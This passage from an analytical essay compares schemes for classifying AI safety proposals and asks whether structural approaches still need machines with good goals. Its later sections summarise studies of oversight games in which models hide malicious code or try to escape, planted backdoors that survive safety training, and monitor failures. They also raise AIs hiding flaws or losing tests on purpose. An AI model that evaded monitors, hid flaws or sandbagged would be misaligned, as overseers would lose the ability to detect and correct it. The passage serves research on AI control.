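| Society of AGIs | Capability control, through incentives | External | Net of AIs |
| Visible projects | Neither | Societal | Net of AIs, as an aid to policing |
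| AGI inside the global brain | Closest to augmentation | Societal, under "do nothing" | One AI, in the form of a network |
| OpenAI's original plan | Incentives for the AIs, but no class for the openness | Societal† | Net of AIs |
| Decentralized AGI networks | Incentives, through payments and ratings | Societal† | One AI, in the form of a network |

### The Nanny and the society of AGIs

The Nanny would limit the capability of every other project, but only its own motivation would make it do this and then hand over power. Bostrom's scheme classifies a method by what it does to the machine itself, so it counts the Nanny as motivation selection and leaves out its control over everyone else. The scheme of Turchin and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it classifies the Nanny as one AI whether its goals are good or terrible.

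The classification also depends on how intelligent the Nanny is. Turchin and colleagues described four versions. The simplest is a worldwide surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is a large AI, built by an international project, that relies more on stored knowledge than quick thinking. The third is a police force of many narrow AIs, and the fourth is the superhuman guardian that Goertzel had in mind.

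The less intelligent the system is, the less its motives matter. The simplest version is close to ordinary government surveillance with better software. Turchin and colleagues hoped for an intermediate system, strong enough to restrain other projects but weak enough for people to control, though nobody has shown that a machine can be both.

A society of AGIs looks like a clear case of control through incentives if only a single member is considered. Bostrom compared this kind of control to a billionaire's charitable foundation. The founder chooses its purpose and directors, which is motivation selection. If she chooses badly, the foundation still has reason to obey the law and treat its staff acceptably, since otherwise it might face fines or closure. A society of AGIs would restrain each member through similar incentives.

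However, the foundation is bound by laws that other people made and enforce. In a society of AGIs, the other AGIs would do most of the enforcing, and nothing outside the society would give it a reason to treat people well. Goertzel and Pitt therefore had to assume that its members shared roughly decent ethics, which is an assumption about their motivation. Sotala and Yampolskiy came to a similar conclusion. They listed AGIs that police one another as an external constraint, but wrote that the idea seemed to be a way of implementing internal constraints rather than an independent proposal.

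They also divide the related ideas among all three of their classes. They treat Hanson's hope that AGIs would respect property law as a societal measure, mutual policing as an external constraint, and Hall and Waser's argument that competition favors cooperative machines as an internal constraint. These ideas support one another, so a reader who looks in only one class will miss part of the case.

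Bostrom saw another problem with relying on a balance of power. If a random word generator chose the foundation's mission, the law might keep the foundation harmless, but the founder would have wasted her money. Similarly, other AGIs might stop an AGI with arbitrary goals from taking over the world, but it would still use its share of resources for something nobody wanted.

### A network with no separate machine

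The global brain has been classified in three ways that are hard to reconcile. Sotala and Yampolskiy put it under "do nothing" because Heylighen saw little risk of the kind they were surveying. Bostrom's closest category is augmentation, since the network starts with people, who already have human values. Turchin and colleagues treat it as one AI, more exactly an "AI-medium". Like a market, it has no goals of its own and gets its power from the interaction of its parts.

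They list SingularityNET in the same group, although its founders wanted many independent AIs. They also list openness under both one AI and many, which is reasonable because open research could lead to either a common technology that everyone uses or many rival systems.

These placements conflict because the schemes rest on different assumptions about whether the AI will ever be separate from the people around it. Bostrom's two classes apply only to a machine that somebody can limit or motivate. If Heylighen was right that no such machine will exist, there is little reason to ask which class to use.

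### What acts on the builders

Openness and transparency act on the people who build AI, so they fall outside both of Bostrom's classes, which are limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants. Publishing a program or letting inspectors into the building where it is developed doesn't change the program itself.

They do address the problem of getting developers to serve their sponsor, which he had left to ordinary management. He allowed that the sponsor could be humanity as a whole, which is close to Hibbard's view that AI designers are everyone's agents. But humanity did not hire these developers and can't fire them or check their backgrounds. The public can therefore make little use of the management techniques that work for a company, and transparency is an attempt to replace them.

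The proposals marked "neither" in the table can change how many projects there are, how fast they work and how careful they are. To see why the number of projects matters, suppose each has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, independently of the others, and a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

| Situation | Chance that no project fails |
|---|---|
| Ten projects, each with a 5% risk | 0.95^10 ≈ 60% |
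| Ten projects, each with a 2.5% risk | 0.975^10 ≈ 78% |
| Five projects, each with a 5% risk | 0.95^5 ≈ 77% |

Halving the number of projects helps about as much as making every machine twice as safe, but Bostrom's scheme includes only the second improvement. If other machines could contain a failure, as supporters of a society of AGIs expect, the number of projects would still matter, but having more of them might help.

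Turchin and colleagues point out that one group can speed up the AI race by itself, but slowing it down takes global cooperation. This favors proposals that any team can carry out, like Goertzel and Pitt's early start, over those that need everyone to wait, though it doesn't make them safer.

Several of Bostrom's own methods depend on the conduct of the people running AI projects. He wrote that a tripwire achieves nothing if impatient managers switch the machine back on, and that projects in a close race may skimp on safeguards. He also thought that, unless the takeoff was slow, a balance of power among AIs might require projects to advance at the same pace so that none pulled ahead. Neither of his two classes of methods includes such an arrangement among projects.

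*Superintelligence 13*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, argues that a project that confines or weakens its AI may soon fall behind someone less careful. Capability control is therefore like slowing AI research, in that it gains time but doesn't solve the problem. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could help people reach a more stable situation. In the comments, a political scientist complained that other readers kept writing "we", as if all AI developers would act alike, when in politics there is always also a "them".

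### A guide for one builder

The best defense of Bostrom's division is that he meant it for someone building a single system. Another reader of *Superintelligence 13* explained why the division covers that case so well. An agent acts because it has a goal and has worked out that the action will achieve it. To make it act differently, someone can change its goal, change its ability to work things out, or change the world so that a different action achieves the goal. Motivation selection changes the goal, and capability control, with its incentive methods, covers the other two.

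Bostrom also warned that if one project made its AI too weak to be dangerous, another system might start the intelligence explosion a little later. He helped develop the race model and later wrote about openness, so he can hardly have thought that controlling one machine was the whole task. Even under the best treaty, someone still has to decide what goals and abilities each permitted machine will have.

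This is a good defense of the division as a checklist for builders, but the two classes aren't a complete list of ways to make AI safer, since they leave out most of what governments or members of the public could do.

### Safety policies in 2025 and 2026

Recent policies draw on all three of Sotala and Yampolskiy's classes. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for dangerous abilities and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. These thresholds resemble Bostrom's tripwires, except that people decide what to do after a bad test result. Developers also use AI models to monitor other models, which is a small-scale version of having AGIs police one another.

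OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models are examples of motivation selection. Both take the form of stated goals, but the companies train their models toward these goals instead of programming them in, so a model may learn goals that differ from the written ones. The transparency laws in California and the European Union are societal measures.

None of these policies limits how many companies may build advanced AI. The international halt that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2025 would limit this. It belongs in the "no AI" group, which includes no proposals from the builders themselves.

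## Do these schemes need friendly machines anyway?

People can enforce a halt on AGI without help from machines, since they only have to find data centers and stop other people from using them. Most of the builders' proposals let AGI arrive, so someone must eventually restrain machines that may be stronger than any human. Critics argue that only friendly machines could do this. If they are right, the builders still have to solve the problem of good goals for the machines that do the restraining.

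### The argument

Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that proposals to integrate AGIs into society would still require someone to know how to build friendly AGIs. Some AGIs might never adopt cooperative values, whatever their environment, so society would have to keep them from gaining much power. Humans and narrow AIs couldn't do this alone for long, because even a soft takeoff would eventually produce very powerful AGIs. The enforcers would therefore have to be AGIs that respect human values.

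The same reasoning extends to structural proposals in general:

1. A structural proposal works only if it can restrain AIs that are stronger than humans.
2. Only AIs of similar strength can restrain them.
3. Those AIs will protect people only if they reliably want to.
4. Nobody can build AIs that reliably want to without knowing how to give an AI good goals.
5. So a structural proposal works only if somebody already knows how to give an AI good goals.

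Sotala and Yampolskiy also argued that integration needs a soft takeoff, but that the right design for a safe AGI could lead to a good outcome even in a hard one. They concluded that it was better, for the time being, to work on safe designs.

This last step is weaker than the rest, because a design can be good enough for one AGI police officer among many but not for a sole ruler. In the earlier example of five AGIs with independent flaws, a design that would fail 10% of the time alone failed less than 1% of the time in a group. A safe design also doesn't stop other people's unsafe AGIs, so the design and the arrangement around it may depend equally on each other.

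### Which proposals depend on good machines

How heavily a proposal relies on friendly machines depends on who must have good values, how good those values must be, and how long they must last while the machines improve themselves.

| Proposal | Who must have good values | How good | For how long | Self-improvement in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | The Nanny | Precise enough to police the world without disaster | Up to 200 years | Slow, if its limits hold |
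| Society of AGIs | Most of the AGIs | Roughly decent toward people as well as one another | Indefinitely | Open-ended |
| AGI inside the global brain | Whoever does most of the network's thinking | Roughly decent | Indefinitely | Open-ended |
| OpenAI's original plan | Most users | Decent people, with AIs that obey them | Indefinitely | Open-ended |
| Decentralized AGI networks | Most agents, and whoever holds the votes | Roughly decent | Indefinitely | Open-ended |
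| Machine inspectors for a treaty | The inspector | Honest enough to report violations and nothing else | As long as the treaty lasts | None required |
| Published code, visible projects | No machine | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |

The argument fits the Nanny best, because a single machine does all the restraining. The objection that a safe Nanny is FAI-complete is the same argument applied to the Nanny alone. Each premise is open to some doubt when applied to the other proposals.

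One premise is that only strong AIs can restrain strong AIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy found a near-consensus that external restrictions might gain time against less advanced AGIs but would be useless against a truly superintelligent one. They also discussed ways to make people stronger, such as "mind uploading", which would copy a human brain into software. Uploaded people could think faster, copy themselves and perhaps control AGIs until somebody built safe ones. But a sped-up team of uploads would have tremendous power, so the plan would depend on a few extremely trustworthy people with good values instead of a machine with good values. Sotala and Yampolskiy also thought AGIs would eventually outperform uploads at everything.

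The premise about motives is that an AGI protects people only if it cares about them. Hanson and Omohundro hoped that self-interest would be enough, but it might only stop the AGIs from fighting each other. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that an AGI has a reason to let others inspect it only as long as it needs them more than they need it. Self-interest is therefore a better reason to expect good behavior from AGIs that are still weak, which people have the least reason to fear, than from powerful ones.

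Values have differed greatly between cultures and generations, so an AGI with "good goals" may need only a small core of them, such as not killing people or forcibly changing their minds. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky answers that leaving out even one value can ruin the result. An AGI that had most human values but did not value novelty might fill the solar system with minds that repeat one highly satisfying experience forever.

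This is a strong objection to letting one AGI design the future. It is weaker against an AGI that only prevents takeovers, because people could go on seeking novelty without its help. But it stays weaker only if the AGI's job stays that limited. Goertzel also wanted the Nanny to help abolish disease and scarcity, so its job was never that limited. A society of AGIs might start with policing and end up running the economy.

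### What openness and transparency can buy

People can publish code and inspect laboratories now, without a friendly machine. But Hibbard and Altman also expected good people's AIs to stop bad people's AIs. Any argument for openness that relies on this depends on AIs that reliably do what decent owners want, so the argument about good machines applies to it too.

Without that expectation, openness can still prevent a monopoly and help outsiders find flaws. Visibility can expose a reckless project or deter people from misusing AI. These benefits reduce the danger, but they don't give any AGI good goals, so someone still has to work on the goals in the meantime.

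A simple model shows how much the time is worth. Suppose that each year there is a small chance *d* that somebody launches a disastrous AGI, and a small chance *s* that researchers find a solution that ends the danger for good. The chance that the solution comes first is roughly

*s* / (*s* + *d*).

If *s* and *d* are both 2%, the chance is 50%. If transparency cuts *d* to 1%, the chance rises to 67%. Doubling *s*, the researchers' yearly chance, to 4% would have the same effect. So lowering the danger can be as useful as working on safe designs, which counts against a general rule that design comes first. But if *s* is zero, the chance is zero however small *d* is, and lowering *d* only postpones the disaster. Openness could also raise *d*, if Bostrom was right that it makes the race closer.

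### The builders' replies

Goertzel and Pitt would object to the word "reliably", since they aimed only for AGIs that were more likely than not to be friendly. If each AGI's values are independent of the others', that is enough to make a friendly majority likely, especially in a large group. Suppose each AGI has a 40% chance of bad values. The chance that most of them have bad values is then about 32% in a group of five, but only about 2% in a group of 101. If each AGI has a 60% chance of bad values, the figures are 68% and 98%.

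A large group therefore magnifies whatever tendency its makers gave it. A majority of decent AIs can restrain a few bad ones, but someone first has to know how to make AIs that are usually decent. Although that is much less than a proof of friendliness, it is still knowledge about how to give machines good goals. The calculation also assumes that the AIs don't share a flaw and that the larger side wins. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that even a network of AGIs a hundred times as intelligent as a purely human one might lose to a single, more sophisticated AGI.

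The builders can also reply that roughly good values are enough if people can correct mistakes. Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted that a soft takeoff might allow "incremental machine ethics", in which people solve moral problems as they arise, without first needing a complete theory. Human law developed in much this way. An AGI with mediocre values and a firm willingness to accept correction might then be safer than one with better values and no such willingness. Engineers would have fewer things to get right at the start, but they would still have to get that willingness right, and people would have to notice the mistakes.

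Limited systems may be easier to make safe than unlimited ones. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed this idea at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His 2015 report proposed combining problem-solvers, each superhuman in its own domain, into very capable systems that lack the traits of a dangerous agent. His 2019 report gave language translation as an example of a safe service that could become superintelligent. A translator needs no theory of human welfare. It is also an easier case than a police force for AGIs because it doesn't have to stop anyone from doing anything.

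People may not keep a limited system limited, either. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed to financial trading, where programs act within fractions of a second because waiting for a person would cost money. The American military planned to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where a person must order each attack, to "on the loop", where a person only supervises and can intervene. Even a system that only gives advice can end up making the decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited a concern that as doctors came to trust APACHE, a program that advised them, they might start following its recommendations automatically, and the recommendations would become hard to challenge.

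### Safe-AI scaffolding

Omohundro proposed using limited AI systems to reach unlimited ones. *Design principles for safe AGI* (2011), a set of slides from Self-Aware Systems, lists ways to control advanced AIs, including social contracts, provable limits and well-chosen preferences, but notes the "conundrum" that people need AIs to do all this. It proposes working in stages, where the systems at each stage are limited enough to be safe and help design the next.

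Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compared this to building a stone arch. A finished arch is stable but a half-built one falls down, so ancient builders put up a wooden form, laid the stones on top of it, and took the wood away when the arch could stand. Safe-AI scaffolding would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers build a limited AI and prove that it will stay within its limits.
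2. That AI helps people model human values and forms of government, and helps prove that a more powerful, less limited AI would be safe.
3. Engineers build the second AI, which helps with the third in the same way.
4. The limits come off gradually, as people learn what a safe unrestricted AI requires.

The early proofs would cover fairly simple properties. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Omohundro, 2013) gives four examples: the program runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down under specified conditions, and limits its self-improvement so that the other constraints still hold. Engineers could in principle impose these constraints on a system whatever its goals were. They would block much of the danger from Omohundro's "drives", because a machine limited to specified resources couldn't take more from people.

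Omohundro's scaffolding proposal is a middle position between the builders and the Institute. He accepted that powerful AIs must have good goals, but he didn't think anyone had to know how to give AIs such goals before building the first advanced systems. His proposal is therefore an objection to the word "already" in the argument's conclusion. Like Goertzel and Pitt, he wanted theory and machines to advance together, but he wanted a proof at each stage, whereas they relied on experience and judgment.

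Omohundro acknowledged that a proof is only as good as the model behind it, and that a machine trying to break its constraints will look for places where the model is wrong. In his example from computer security, two programs on the same computer were supposed to be completely separate, but one stole the other's secret key by observing traces left in the processor's temporary memory. The attack could succeed even when the separation worked as designed, because the design didn't account for those traces. He also conceded that physical hardware allows only probable guarantees, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory.

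He therefore wanted machines that both obey provable constraints and want to obey them. This means that even the first stage depends on the machines' motives, though these are simpler, since wanting to stay on one computer is much easier to define than wanting people to flourish.

The harder part comes when the early AIs help model human values. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which a program doesn't work as its makers think it does, from philosophical failure, in which they build the wrong thing and it works. Proofs are a good defense against technical failure, but if the model of human values is wrong, a later AI can provably follow it and still do terrible harm.

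In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the stronger claim that building AGIs which provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee control. They expected AI to make this feasible soon by helping with the proofs and with working out what happens inside neural networks. People would still have to specify the requirements, which is manageable for a rule such as "never copy yourself to another computer" but much harder for the Nanny's mandate to do nothing that most people would reject.

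### Small errors and final failures

Pessimists answer that small errors in an AI's values may grow. Each AI in a scaffold helps design the next, so a subtle flaw in one can pass to its successors, which have more power to act on it. Suppose each stage has a 10% chance of introducing a serious flaw, and engineers rebuild a stage whenever a check finds such a flaw. The table shows the chance that at least one gets through.

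| Number of stages | No checks | Checks catch half the flaws | Checks catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 24% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% | 20% |

The last column is encouraging for the builders, because fairly good checks there make up for fairly poor values. Pessimists would say that nobody can keep the checks that good, because the machines become harder to understand at each stage and a flawed one has reason to hide its flaw. Shorter steps would make each new machine easier to check but would add more stages.

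Pessimists also think there may be no chance to recover from the first serious failure. Aircraft engineers learned a great deal from crashes, but if an AGI takes over the world, nobody will be able to build a better one. This is the best answer to the claim that rough goodness is enough, because flaws can be corrected only while people are still able to correct them. The argument is less persuasive if weaker machines fail first, in similar ways and with smaller consequences. The builders expected that, but a machine that hid its flaws until it was strong would produce no small failures to learn from.

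There is limited evidence on whether flaws get harder to fix as models grow. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) trained open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and measured how much computing it took to reduce several faults to a fixed level. For false answers, the amount barely changed with size. For a tendency to state risky aims, it grew roughly as size to the power 0.48, so a model 144 times as large needed about 11 times as much computing. At that rate, developers who increased this computing in proportion to model size would easily have enough. However, the growth rates for both faults rose among the largest models, and the results for flattery were inconclusive.

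Canale also planted a "backdoor", a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behavior. Without that knowledge, general safety training failed to remove it in four of the five sizes. This suggests that people can correct the errors they see with reasonable effort, which helps the builders, but that ordinary training can miss the ones they don't see, as pessimists fear. Canale makes no claim about the leading models. Because people did all the correcting, the experiments also don't show what happens to a flaw when an AI redesigns itself.

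### Testing AI overseers

If overseers could be much weaker than the machines they watch, people wouldn't have to trust any very powerful AI. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain on this principle, in which humans would check an AGI slightly more intelligent than themselves, that AGI would check a somewhat more intelligent one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who describe the proposal, objected that one system might misjudge the next, that communication might break down along the chain, and that the chain needs a trustworthy system at the bottom.

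In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well such a chain would work. They had language models of different abilities play four games, sometimes as a "Guard" and sometimes as a "Houdini" trying to get past one. In one game, Houdini hid a malicious function in a working program and the Guard inspected the code. In another, Houdini played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, while another model narrated. The other two were a debate before a judge and Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer.

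They scored general ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A gap of 400 points means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. From the results, Engels and colleagues calculated how often a chain of trusted overseers would succeed across such a gap:

- Debate: 51.7%
- Mafia: 13.5%
- Hidden code: 10.0%
- Escape: 9.4%

The rates fell further for stronger systems. This supports the premise that overseers need to be nearly as strong as the systems they oversee. However, the large difference between debate and the other games suggests that people can make oversight easier by choosing the right task. Greater ability helped the attacker more than the Guard in the game with hidden code, but it helped the Guard more in the other three.

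The study assumes that the Guards are on the right side, so it can't test the premise about motives. Most of the chains fail even with the problem of motives already solved for the overseers.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) points to another requirement. Nine language models acted as safety monitors, and even when the evidence was clearest, they scored on average 39.1 percentage points below the best possible result. More capable models did not do detectably better, though nine models are too few to rule out a modest effect. Several leading models were among the worst because they gave the same verdict whatever the evidence. A 20-line program achieved the best possible score, and the models nearly matched it once they were told what to compare.

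These monitors were clearly strong enough, but they also needed to know what to look for, a requirement the four premises leave out. The result also counts against the premise that only a strong AI can restrain a strong AI, since a tiny program was enough once somebody had defined the violation exactly. That favors narrow machine inspectors and Omohundro's early constraints over a Nanny or a society of AGIs, which would have to recognize kinds of harm that nobody had defined in advance.

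In both studies, people knew the right answers, so they could grade the overseers. With a much stronger system, they might not know that an overseer had missed something. The attackers in the games were also following instructions in a prompt. An AI with bad goals of its own might recognize such a game as a test and lose on purpose.
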